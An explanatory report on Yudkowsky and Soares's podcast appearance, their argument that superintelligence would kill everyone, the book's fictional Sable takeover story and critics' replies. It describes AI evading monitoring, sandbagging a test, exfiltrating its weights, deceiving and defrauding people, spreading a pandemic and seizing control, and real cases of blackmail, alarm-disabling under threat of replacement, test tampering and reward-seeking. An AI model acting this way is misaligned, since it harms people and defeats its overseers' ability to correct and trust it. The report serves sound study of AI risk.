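# Yudkowsky and Soares on Sam Harris's Making Sense: the argument and extinction scenario of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

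## What Yudkowsky and Soares argued on the episode, and how Harris tested it

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, every human being will die. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from AI. Soares, who earlier worked at Microsoft and Google, is its president.

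On 16 September 2025, the day their book came out in the United States, Yudkowsky and Soares appeared on episode 434 of Sam Harris's podcast, *Making Sense*. Harris is a best-selling author with a philosophy degree from Stanford and a neuroscience doctorate from UCLA, according to Making Sense (2025). He told listeners that Yudkowsky was among the first people to make him worried about AI. Harris and Yudkowsky had already talked on the show in February 2018, in episode 116. Their topics included the AI arms race and the possibility of a future AI deceiving people (Making Sense, *AI*, 2018).

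Only the first 36 minutes of episode 434 are public, and the rest is for subscribers. The show notes, Making Sense's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), cover the whole conversation. The public portion only begins to discuss two of the topics in them, why many prominent people in tech remain sceptical and why the guests think superintelligence would necessarily end humanity. The notes also list when superintelligence might arrive, how to avoid a catastrophe, and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations in so large a universe), but none of these comes up in the public portion. Sable, the fictional AI whose story the book tells, does not come up there either. StationLM's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), a machine transcript of the public portion, has no speaker labels. Some lines are plainly Yudkowsky's or Soares's, because Harris calls on one of them by name or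 the speaker mentions his own past. This report attributes the other lines to "the guests".

### What the guests mean by alignment

Yudkowsky said he grew up around science fiction and was influenced early on by the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that forecasts stop working once they include something smarter than the forecaster. At first this did not frighten him. Humanity had grown a bit smarter, more powerful and nicer over its history, so he assumed that anything very smart would automatically be nice. He began to have doubts in 2001, and by 2003 he thought the matter was a big deal. Soares, who was 13 in 2003, read Yudkowsky's arguments in 2013, found them persuasive and ended up running MIRI.

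The institute set out to solve the alignment problem, which Yudkowsky defined for Harris as the problem of making a very powerful AI that steers the world where its makers wanted it to go. A chess program is the easy case because the programmer defines which positions count as a win, and the program steers the board towards one of them. An AI that is aligned in this sense isn't necessarily good. Yudkowsky said that if a chatbot talks people into suicide, alignment has failed if its developers didn't want that outcome, but has succeeded if they did, though niceness has perhaps failed.

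Harris asked whether the goal could fairly be summarized as a superintelligence that always accepts correction and always tries to increase human flourishing. His guests distinguished three targets: an AI that carries out orders without unexpected side effects, an AI that runs the galaxy on benevolent principles with no particular human in charge, and an AI that is itself a good citizen living a life it enjoys. Harris was not sure he would want an AI with its own idea of fun. The guests replied that they would love to have the problem of choosing a target, because nobody can yet make an AI pursue any target in a way that would hold as it matured into a superintelligence.

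The book's title uses the word "anyone" because, if no developer can aim the system, it makes no difference whether the developer is kind or greedy. The same belief led MIRI to change course. The guests said alignment research was falling so far behind AI capabilities that the two lines "were not going to cross". In 2024, MIRI made public communication and policy change its top priority, hoping governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

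### The argument, premise by premise

Harris asked for the core of the thesis: what is intrinsically wrong with building superhuman AI, and why does it not matter who builds it? The guests answered in pieces over the rest of the public portion. Put in order, the pieces make an argument with four premises:

1. Developers grow modern AIs instead of crafting them, and do not understand the minds that result.
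2. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers intended.
3. Whatever goal an AI pursues, survival and resources help it get there.
4. A superintelligence pursuing a strange goal kills people as a side effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AIs as "grown, not crafted" because of how they are trained. In traditional software, somebody wrote each line and knew what it was for. A modern AI starts as an enormous set of numbers, called weights, with random values. Suppose the first training text begins "once upon a time" and the untrained model outputs gibberish. An automated procedure called gradient descent very slightly increases every weight that pushed the model towards the word "once" and decreases every weight that pushed it towards some other word. It repeats this for most of the writing that anyone can collect, in data centres that draw as much electricity as a small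 city. After enough of this, the AI starts talking. Later phases reward it for solving puzzles or for giving answers that people click thumbs up on.

A language model consists of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, which the computer multiplies and adds to calculate a probability for each possible next word. One guest warned against picturing a fairy-tale module that somebody turns up or down. The guests said that people understand the procedure that adjusts the numbers but don't know what any of the numbers mean.

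Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful in writing. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers with a flat no, but then describes a case of partial understanding. A small Llama model, like other models of the time, answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while answering, and found strong activity associated with dates, Bible verses and the 11 September attacks. Among dates and verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but remarked that the same repair in a five-line program would have been trivial. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could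 have explained every number in their machine. The spoken version of the claim is therefore a little too strong, but understanding still lags very far behind what a developer would need to inspect a model's goals.

If developers can only nudge numbers towards better answers, they are selecting for behaviour without seeing what produces it. The guests' example on the episode was ChatGPT's flattery. Users with signs of mania brought the chatbot ideas they said would revolutionise physics, and in long conversations it told them they were the chosen one instead of suggesting they get some sleep. OpenAI had tried to prevent this, and had put direct instructions against flattery in the prompt.

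Harris asked how a company repairs such a fault, using the example of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On 8 July 2025 Grok had begun calling itself MechaHitler, an incident that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, also from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement. The company can change the system prompt, which is standing text that the model receives along with the user's text. Or it can fine-tune the model by writing new examples with the answers it wants and running the same tuning on those, starting from the trained weights. In the guests' example, Grok is asked whether it would like to kill Jews, and fine-tuning turns up the weights that contribute to "no" and turns down the weights that contribute to "yes". This takes much less work than the original training, and it makes "Hitler" a less likely next word without anyone having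 to learn why the word was likely.

These cases show that companies failed to get the behaviour they wanted, but not that a much smarter AI would hold goals incompatible with human life, since a company might keep finding and fixing faults as its models improve. The book argues for that further claim with an analogy to evolution, which does not come up in the public portion. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), natural selection favoured early humans who sought out energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sugar. Once humans could remake their food, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no energy. In the same way, an AI that earned approval from people during training might, with more power over its surroundings, drug people into expressing approval. The taste for sugar stopped leading people to energy only after they became capable.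 A good deal of the thesis depends on whether AI follows the same pattern, because if it does, good behaviour from a weak system is little evidence of how a strong one would behave.

The premise about survival came up in response to Harris's most direct challenge. He said that many people who dismissed the alignment problem used to rely on the argument that these systems are not "murderous primates". Natural selection did not build them on top of older drives to survive and compete, the argument went, so they would have no reason to want to go on existing, or to want anything that nobody had programmed into them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes a similar view in *What Does AI Want?*, where he writes that evolved creatures have fixed drives and a deep impulse towards self-preservation, whereas digital systems have narrow programmed targets and do nothing until somebody asks them something.

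The guests answered with the example of a robot that has no survival instinct but has to fetch coffee from across a busy road. If it walks in front of a bus, no coffee arrives, so a robot able to foresee this will wait. As one guest put it, "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." Staying intact is an instrumental goal here, meaning that the robot pursues it because it helps with another goal. Money, computing power and raw materials help with nearly any task, and in the book's argument, they are instrumental goals too.

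They also objected to the word "programmed". In 2023 Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot built on an OpenAI model, declared its love for a reporter, tried to break up his marriage and attempted blackmail. Engineers couldn't fix this by changing "blackmail reporters" from true to false in the source code, because no such line existed. Nobody writes goals into these systems, so the fact that nobody wrote in a bad goal is not reassuring.

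Neither reply fully explains why a trained machine would come to have a goal and plan several steps ahead. The coffee robot does both from the start, and Sydney's unintended outbursts hardly amount to the steady pursuit of an end. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, offers an explanation. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and a system that gives up at the first obstacle will not cure ageing, and probably not cancer. Training for success at hard tasks therefore also trains persistence. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a security exercise in which OpenAI's o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. One of the servers was not running because the programmers had made a mistake. The model found an open port, started the server itself and completed the task, although it had been trained to solve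 puzzles generally, not to hack. This is consistent with Boudry's picture of a machine that sits idle until asked. The coffee robot also sits idle until somebody wants coffee, and the worry is about what it does to get the coffee.

The guests argued the last premise briefly, with an analogy. People who build a skyscraper kill the ants on the site, not out of hatred but because they have other plans for the ground. A superintelligence would likewise kill humans as a by-product of "transforming the world towards its own alien ends". According to AI Frontiers, the book uses orangutans for its comparison. Most people would prefer to see orangutans thrive, but people clear their forests anyway.

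The public portion of the episode has almost nothing on why humans, who unlike ants can fight back, would lose such a conflict. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can copy itself at once, think faster than people and work around the clock. They compare the conflict to a game against Stockfish, a strong chess program, where the winner is an easy call but the moves are a hard call. They made the same distinction to Harris about AI in general, saying that its path had zigzagged in ways they never claimed to foresee and that only the endpoint was predictable. Timing is also a hard call. In *The Problem*, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

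The chess comparison is persuasive because people have watched humans lose to chess programs for decades. No such record exists for superintelligence, and the prediction is only as secure as the earlier premises about goals. Soares also attaches conditions to it. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked in October 2025 whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, Soares said yes, if it is built with "anything remotely like modern methods" and with the present lack of understanding.

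### What Harris pressed, and what he let pass

In the 36-minute public portion, Harris mostly voices sceptics' objections and does not press his own. Early on he says they will spend a lot of time diagnosing why people's intuitions about AI are so bad, or at least seem so bad to his guests, a framing sympathetic to them. After the coffee robot and Sydney, he asks for a layman's account of gradient descent, not whether the two replies are enough. No one challenges the evolution analogy or the chess comparison in this portion.

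Harris came closest to a challenge of his own when discussing the AI in a box. Yudkowsky had spent years on thought experiments in which a laboratory keeps a powerful AI sealed off, talks to it, and must decide whether to let it out. Harris pointed out that this doesn't seem to be happening. Millions of people use a model as soon as it is plausibly useful, he said, and only then does anyone find out that Grok is "a proud Nazi". He asked whether all that effort had gone into a situation that never arose.

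Yudkowsky answered that people used to tell him superintelligence was no threat because they would keep it in a fortress on the Moon and blow up the fortress if anything went wrong. If he had replied that companies would train AIs on internet-connected machines before any safety testing, they would have called that ridiculous, and he could not have proved them wrong. So he accepted their premise and argued that the AI would still talk to people, who come to believe false things in repeatable ways that another mind could exploit. He wanted to show that even careful companies would fail, though he said that "in reality, yes, the future companies are just careless."

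The logic holds up, because an argument that applies to a sealed-off AI applies at least as well to one that is open to the public. But public access has also let outsiders see the faults, an effect the thought experiments left out. Sydney's threats, Grok's MechaHitler and ChatGPT's flattery all came to light among ordinary users, and they make up most of the guests' evidence.

Harris did nearly all the talking about the Turing test. For some seventy years, people had expected a landmark moment when they could no longer tell a machine from a person in conversation. Harris said that if the moment came, it lasted about five seconds. He said language models write too well to pass for human and also make odd mistakes that no human would make, so they fail the test "by passing it so spectacularly". Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on the test, because whether a machine can pass for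 a person has no bearing on what it would do with power.

Harris also asked what had surprised them. One surprise was that policymakers began to ask about AI after ChatGPT, and that the simple version of the argument was enough for them. One of the guests would arrive at meetings with a book's worth of counter-arguments that he turned out not to need. He thought people in Silicon Valley were harder to persuade because their salaries depend on not believing the argument. That may be right, though people outside the field have also heard fewer replies to the argument. Another surprise was that confusing sentences can now defeat computers, as they did when Captain Kirk used them in *Star Trek*. As late as 2015, Yudkowsky would have called that a scriptwriter's convenience.

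The joke drew on Moravec's paradox, the old observation in AI that what is easy for humans is hard for computers, and vice versa. On that basis, much of the field, including Yudkowsky, expected machines to do mathematics and science before they could write a passable school essay, but the essays came first. He said current models could solve some classes of problems but were "not doing original brilliant math research", even though AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result also mentioned in the conversation. AI systems now prove important new theorems, so his remark is out of date. It described AI at the time and supports none of the four premises, but it does bear out what the guests said about hard calls.

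### The examination forecast

One of the guests also said that in six months or two years, people might be boasting that their language models do the right thing under observation and give the right answers on ethics tests. He compared this to the examinations of imperial China, where candidates won promotion by writing convincing essays on Confucian ethics. The examinations selected people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, but did not reliably fill the government with ethical officials.

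Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about Anthropic's chatbot in *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish what an AI knows from what it cares about. A model can correctly state that an action causes harm without that harm affecting what it does next. They compare a language model to a sober actress who has learned to imitate many different drunks in a bar. An audience can learn much more from her performance about what she is able to do than about what she wants.

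The forecast makes the thesis hard to test. If a deceptive model and a well-meaning one would both pass a test, passing is weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, and better scores will not change their minds. Evidence that could change their minds has to come from inside the model, or from what it does when it doesn't know anyone is checking. Harris was getting to this near the end of the free portion of the episode. He read aloud from an article in *The Atlantic* about a simulation by Anthropic, in which an imagined executive was trapped in a room with life-threatening heat and too little oxygen. AI models facing replacement by a system with different goals frequently shut off the room's alarms. The free recording stops as Harris begins to say that this was presumably a situation where the AI didn't know.

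## The Sable story, step by step

The story of Sable comes from Part II of the book, "One Extinction Scenario", and neither guest tells it in the public portion of the episode. Sable is an AI that a fictional company called Galvanic trains in the near future. The story covers about three years, from an overnight mathematics test to Sable's dismantling of the planet. SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarises the plot chapter by chapter. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a document by AI in Context, which made a video based on the story, quotes many of the technical passages.

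### Realization

Sable differs from earlier AIs in three ways. It has a long-term memory more like a human's, so it remembers what it learns. It also performs better the more machines it runs on, which the book compares to 200,000 brains sharing their memories rather than 200,000 people talking to each other. And it talks in English but mostly reasons in vectors, lists of 16,384 numbers. The training method is new, and nobody at Galvanic knows in advance what Sable will be able to do. This illustrates the argument's first premise, that AIs are grown and not crafted.

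Galvanic tests Sable on a set of hard mathematics problems, running it for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. One problem is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which was still unproved when the book came out.

Sable thinks 100 vectors a second on each GPU, or 20 million a second across all of them. Over the 16-hour run (57,600 seconds), that comes to about 1.15 trillion vectors. The book rounds this down to a trillion and counts each vector as one English word. A person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 70 million words a year and need about 14,000 years to reach a trillion. If a vector holds more meaning than a word, the figure is higher still. The calculation measures only the amount of Sable's thinking, not its quality. But nobody at Galvanic could read through the night's work the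 next morning, even if it were in English.

According to SuperSummary, Sable uses roughly 13,000 parallel lines of thought for its assigned mathematics. It spends the rest of its capacity on gaining knowledge and improving the way it thinks. If each line of thought occupies one GPU, the mathematics gets less than 7 per cent of the machines. Sable's training included games, challenges involving deception and hard problems of many kinds, which strengthened a tendency to seek knowledge and use resources efficiently. Galvanic wanted a good problem-solver and got these broader tendencies as well, which illustrates the second premise, about unintended goals. *Resources › Part II*, the authors' index of design questions, gives the same reason for Sable's way of thinking, that AI is liable to end up with strange preferences that nobody intended.

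Galvanic has trained its AIs not to escape and has tested half a dozen safeguards on earlier models. During the night, Sable's way of thinking changes so much that the company's monitoring no longer detects the thoughts it is supposed to catch. Sable realises that it could accomplish more without Galvanic's constraints. The third premise applies here, because freedom is an instrumental goal for Sable. It does not hate confinement, just as the coffee robot does not fear death.

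Sable also knows that Galvanic will train it further the next day based on its answers, and it thinks in a way that will pass its plans on to future copies. It solves a few of the more modest problems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, but holds back because a proof would attract more attention than it wants. The engineers are pleased with the results and do the extra training. Days later, they release Sable to corporate customers.

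The episode's forecast about examining AIs concerned ones that look better than they are. Sable deliberately does worse than it could, which misleads its examiners just as badly. If an AI can choose to underperform, its score shows only the minimum it can do, and the company can't measure how much more it is capable of.

### Expansion

Once customers are running copies of Sable on their own networks, the copies begin to coordinate. Sable gets its weights, an eight-terabyte file, out of Galvanic and starts running on 2,000 GPUs that nobody is monitoring. The book describes several ways this could happen, without claiming that any one of them is right.

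Sable now tries to make itself smarter, but it faces an alignment problem of its own. Gradient descent would alter its goals, and it is not intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand while keeping them. An AI with different goals would not pursue the ones Sable has now, so Sable stops trying to improve itself. When it wants more ability in a particular field, it builds specialised versions of itself and cripples them so that they follow orders. Sable is a grown mind that does not understand its own workings, and it treats other grown minds with the caution that Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to show.

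Since Sable can't safely become much smarter, it tries to extend its reach. Galvanic makes a smaller version of each successful model, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it distilled o3 into o3-mini. Sable makes sure that the public version, Sable-mini, is exactly what it wants. After the release, Sable can attend to practically everyone on Earth. Over the next two months it gathers money, some by fraud and some by ordinary freelance work. It also befriends isolated people, finds humans who will act on its behalf and encourages research on robots. These are the resources described in the third premise. They are useful for almost any goal, so the story's logic doesn't depend on exactly what Sable's final goals are.

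After another three months, Sable treats competitors as its main threat. It hinders rival companies' AI projects but can't reach some military laboratories whose networks are cut off from the outside world. It also can't simply get rid of humanity, because people still run the power stations, factories and data centres it depends on. It needs to weaken human control while keeping the technology working, so it causes a pandemic that starts as a mild illness and later gives people cancer, leaving them dependent on AI for treatment.

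People then give Sable much of what it still lacks. They devote every GPU in the world to running Sable-mini, which needs an hour to propose a treatment for one patient. Researchers trying to save lives make it more efficient, halving that time within a week. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, more than 800 million people at today's population. AI researchers have died in disproportionate numbers, and with so many jobs empty, resistance to automation has disappeared. A year later, the cancers are coming back despite treatment, and factories are producing humanoid robots to replace the dead. After one more year, the book addresses the reader, whose AI doctor has just diagnosed cancer.

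Sable spreads the disease deliberately, killing people to stop rival AIs and loosen human control. The pandemic is therefore an extreme case of the third premise, and the deaths in this chapter do not fit the guests' comparison with ants on a building site. The fourth premise, that a superintelligence kills people as a side effect, becomes important only in the last chapter.

### Ascension

For some time, a shrinking human population keeps the world running alongside the robots. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable comes to fully understand its own cognition, which removes the obstacle that stopped it earlier. It writes a more intelligent version of itself that keeps its memories and preferences, solving the alignment problem that Galvanic never solved for Sable. It then uses the extra intelligence to repeat the process, and this recursive self-improvement quickly turns it into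 a superintelligence.

By this point, humanity has already lost. Nearly everything that decides the outcome happens while Sable is still well short of superintelligence and companies, governments and armies are all still working. Readers therefore have to accept more to believe the story than to believe the book's title, which concerns what a superintelligence would do.

Sable then develops technologies at or near the limits of physics. Within about a week, it has molecular factories that outperform ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in living cells. The next machines can copy themselves using common elements from the air, perhaps as often as once an hour. At that rate, one machine becomes almost 17 million in a day. Fusion reactors multiply until the only limit is getting rid of heat. Sable uses the oceans as coolant and lets the Earth warm until they boil.

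Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would probably kill the remaining humans deliberately eventually. If it didn't, they would die from the heat, or when solar collectors destroyed the crops, or when a swarm of panels around the sun blocked the light. The fourth premise applies fully here, and the argument depends little on whether people die as an incidental step or a by-product. Sable turns the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and interstellar probes. Distant aliens who solved their own alignment problem might survive, but they would be blocked by galaxies already taken.

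*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the ending as Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess at what is physically possible. They regard the particular inventions as speculative but are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits. Some of the ideas are much older than the book, such as the boiling oceans, which draw on a 2000 paper by Robert Freitas about self-replicating machines that consume a planet's ecosystems. The chapter is also meant to show the scale of what is at stake, and Yudkowsky and Soares say it doesn't matter how close to the limits an AI could get. A reader who doubts the hourly doubling can therefore reject it without affecting the case for extinction, which the earlier chapters have to support.

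### Why the authors told it this way

In a coda, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the techniques behind Sable, Galvanic's safety measures and Sable's strategies are all illustrations. They predict only the ending, in which humanity has no chance against superintelligent AI if development continues as a competitive arms race. They return to their comparison with a chess game against Stockfish: "that you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call".

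*Resources for Part II*, another page of the supplement, explains why a plausible story can still be unlikely. Each choice in the plot may seem reasonable, but the chance that all of them come true falls quickly as the choices add up. In a made-up example, ten independent steps that are each 80 per cent likely have about an 11 per cent chance of all happening. Yudkowsky and Soares say the ending is still easy to predict because many paths lead to it.

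One story can't demonstrate that. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they write that ten stories, or a hundred, might be more convincing, but that they had neither the time nor the space. They chose this one because it was "plausible and easy to write". It starts as soon as possible because a later start would have meant inventing the years in between, and the extra details would have distracted readers and made the plot less believable. The early date doesn't mean they expect these events soon.

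They suggest three other openings:

- A breakthrough in long-term memory, lifelong learning or learning from less data produces AIs that are far more generally intelligent than any before them.
- Language models stop improving and people decide the boom is over, but researchers keep tinkering for a decade or more until they find a better algorithm.
- No breakthrough ever comes. AIs improve gradually and spread through the economy, people patch the faults as they appear, and things are mostly fine until, on an ordinary Tuesday, the AIs become able to push humanity aside if they work together.

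The gradual opening matters most for the argument because it doesn't require one AI to suddenly outgrow its safeguards in a single night. It does require the AIs to cooperate against people and to have kept unwanted goals through years of repairs. The supplement gives this opening only a few sentences, so the only change the book illustrates in detail is a sudden one. Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story. In their experience, the optimistic stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. They also say their case rests on the arguments in Part I, and that is the right way to read the story, because it shows how the premises could fit together but adds no evidence that they are true.

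Yudkowsky and Soares also chose the story's pace deliberately. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* describes the scenario as especially slow and comprehensible among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from the opening of "Realization" to the contents of "Ascension". Yudkowsky and Soares find that entirely plausible, and point to the morning in August 1945 when the world learned of the atomic bomb. But they thought such a fast story would be harder to believe. The months Sable spends gathering money and helpers give readers events they can picture, but also make the forecast look as if it depended on those events.

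Galvanic's behaviour needed a similar compromise. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they made the company careless because real ones are, and that they expect real companies to make more blunders, sooner, and stupider ones. A more careful company would also have required a smarter AI and a later date, which are harder to write. They could imagine a worse company, but they gave Galvanic AI supervisors and honeypots, which are traps that tempt a model to misbehave where its makers can see, so that readers would not put Sable's success down to cynicism about the industry. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they argue that the outcome depends on the most reckless company, because three laboratories' refusal to build a superintelligence does not stop a fourth from building it.

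Yudkowsky and Soares call Galvanic's carelessness one of the weakest points in the story, because events could easily have gone differently there. Galvanic could have declined to connect so many GPUs. It could have shut Sable down at the first warning signs, and given up altogether if later attempts showed the same signs. The authors place the point of no return at the moment when the company sees warnings and continues. The extinction they describe follows from that decision, which is the target of the book's call for a halt.

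### The 80,000 Hours retelling

Messinger and Floyd announced a film version of the story in *New Video* (10 March 2026). The film appeared on AI in Context, a YouTube channel that Aric Floyd hosts for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. The team had already made popular videos about the AI forecast *AI 2027* and Grok's MechaHitler episode, but felt they had not addressed their main message directly. They wanted to go through one whole argument for why losing control of AI could be catastrophic, and they used the book's. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours. The video also includes people with other views of the book, such as Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, and the makers say where they disagree with the book.

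They had 40 minutes for the story and the book's core arguments, so they cut some of the plot. For example, the video simplifies the pandemic, which comes in several waves in the book. Other changes bring Sable closer to existing AI. In the video it reasons in tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models read and write, instead of raw vectors. It runs as many separate copies instead of one mind spread across hundreds of thousands of GPUs. It also adjusts its own weights directly, while the book's Sable influences the training that Galvanic is about to do.

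AI in Context say that none of this is a criticism of the book's realism, since AIs could plausibly gain the missing abilities within a few years. They argue that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create a dangerous situation, without major changes in design. The video's web page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists research on individual plot elements, including AIs that resist being shut down and AIs that notice they are being tested.

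The changes make the beginning of the story easier to accept, because the viewer no longer has to assume three new abilities at once. But they also remove the book's explanation for why Galvanic's alarms fail, which is that Sable's thoughts have turned into a language the safeguards were never tested on. An AI that reasons in words leaves a record its makers can at least try to read, so the story needs another reason for the company to miss what is happening.

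The shorter plot confused at least one viewer. In a comment under Messinger and Floyd's announcement, Simon Newstead praised the production but asked what Sable had done to stop its competitors, and why the virus stopped at 10 per cent. In the book, Sable is already hindering rival projects before the outbreak, and the pandemic does not stop at a tenth of humanity. Sable keeps the survivors alive while it needs them to run its machines.

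## Where critics disagree, and what the evidence shows

Some of the book's sharpest critics also worry about superintelligence. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk*, says she takes the danger seriously. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, written for the legal and security site Lawfare, thinks that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Both object to Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty, and both found weak points in the Sable story.

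### Whether the story depends on a sudden jump

Collier argues that humanity gets only one shot at the real test, as the book claims, only if there is a fast takeoff, meaning that AI goes from below human level to far above it so quickly that earlier lessons stop applying. If AI improves steadily, people can study each generation of systems and apply what they learn to the next. She found two sentences about fast takeoff in the book's introduction and no defence of the idea. She also thinks the record so far is evidence against a fast takeoff. AI has improved along fairly predictable lines, and it has spent plenty of time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, where Yudkowsky once expected it to spend almost none.

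A MIRI researcher answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials stand for the book's title). Sable can't improve itself much until humanity has already lost, and the researcher says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that a takeover doesn't require runaway self-improvement. To defend the claim that humanity gets only one try, the researcher compares superintelligence to a killer asteroid that astronomers have only just detected. What engineers know about spacecraft would help, but if the mission to deflect the asteroid failed, nobody would be left to try again.

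In a comment under the reply, Collier agreed that she had made the book's assumption sound too extreme. She still thought the story needed a radical break between Sable and earlier systems, since Sable gains both the ability and the desire to escape overnight. Another commenter objected that Sable looks for ways around obstacles, as earlier models did, and is just better at it. Collier answered that if Sable only does more of what OpenAI's o1 did, then what companies learned from o1 should help them contain Sable. The asteroid comparison doesn't address this point, because it explains why the last test is final but not why people would come to it unprepared.

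In the story, the jump comes from parallel scaling, a new method that makes Sable think better the more machines it runs on. The blogger Scott Alexander, who recommends the book, called the story "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". *The title is reasonable*, a post defending the book, quotes his remark and replies that the jump is about what anyone should expect if current trends continue. Galvanic would have run Sable on fewer machines first and then on many more, as real companies do. That makes the jump more believable, but it also makes it harder to believe that the company was surprised, because the smaller runs would have given it some idea of what to expect.

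AI companies now run large teams of AI agents. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes a biologist who suspected that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes dozens of agents, under one researcher, writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The DNA search lasted longer than Sable's 16-hour night, but both projects used teams of separate agents, whereas Sable is one mind spread over 200,000 chips. AI in Context list parallel scaling among the abilities that today's best models lack.

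On 20 November 2026, 14 months after the book came out, AI reached the milestone that the story sets on Sable's first night. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had, "working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He released no ordinary paper, and the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that by the next day, independent mathematicians had run the code through several proof-checkers and found every step valid.

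Sable could have proved the Riemann hypothesis in a night without help. Alpöge and Claude needed months of repeated work, which Alpöge directed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in an easier area of mathematics, then moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and he says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. An intermediate step came in August, when Anthropic reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had found a related result while trying. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution. It was solved three months later, which looked like a jump to outsiders but took the people involved months of work. Expert guidance may also matter less than this case suggests. Torres notes that in October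 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt.

So it wasn't far-fetched for Yudkowsky and Soares to imagine that an AI could soon prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the 2026 proof doesn't support the rest of their story about Sable's night, in which the same system also decides that it would be better off free, hides what it can do and prepares to escape. No takeover accompanied the proof. Collier expects a wide range of ability levels at which AIs outperform human experts but still can't take over the world, and so far events fit her view better than the story.

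### Whether human text gives an AI human values

Collier thinks that AIs being grown rather than crafted may count against the book. Companies grow their models on human writing, which carries human values and habits of thought, so a model's faults should be recognisably human, and she says they have been. Chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps them coming back, which is profitable. Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a reporter's marriage, behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend. Companies have also got much better at preventing this kind of outburst. When Collier wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and open hostility was extremely rare.

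She also points out that Yudkowsky was already predicting alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AIs by hand. If he reaches the same conclusion about hand-written and grown AIs, it can't rest on how they are made. Kraus has a related doubt about the book's analogy with evolution, because no engineer was there to pause natural selection, run tests and change course.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* questions whether anyone knows what Sydney's motives were, or whether it had any. The post lists faults less obvious than hostility, such as Grok's MechaHitler episode, users drawn into delusions, and models that quietly switch off the tests their code is supposed to pass. It also quotes Yudkowsky on how his worry has changed. He now expects training to get some of an AI's aims roughly right in the situations it covers, but in other situations, whatever best satisfies those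 aims may be very far from what the developers hoped for. On this view, an AI could pick up much of human value from its reading and still do something terrible once it had more options. That is a better argument than the one Collier attacks, but harder to test on today's models.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a small part of the argument in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). In ordinary use, whatever earns a model a high score is usually also what its users want, so its behaviour doesn't show which of the two it is pursuing. To distinguish them, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. They taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers favoured another, then recorded which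 behaviour it chose. Later versions chose the grader's preference more often than earlier ones did.

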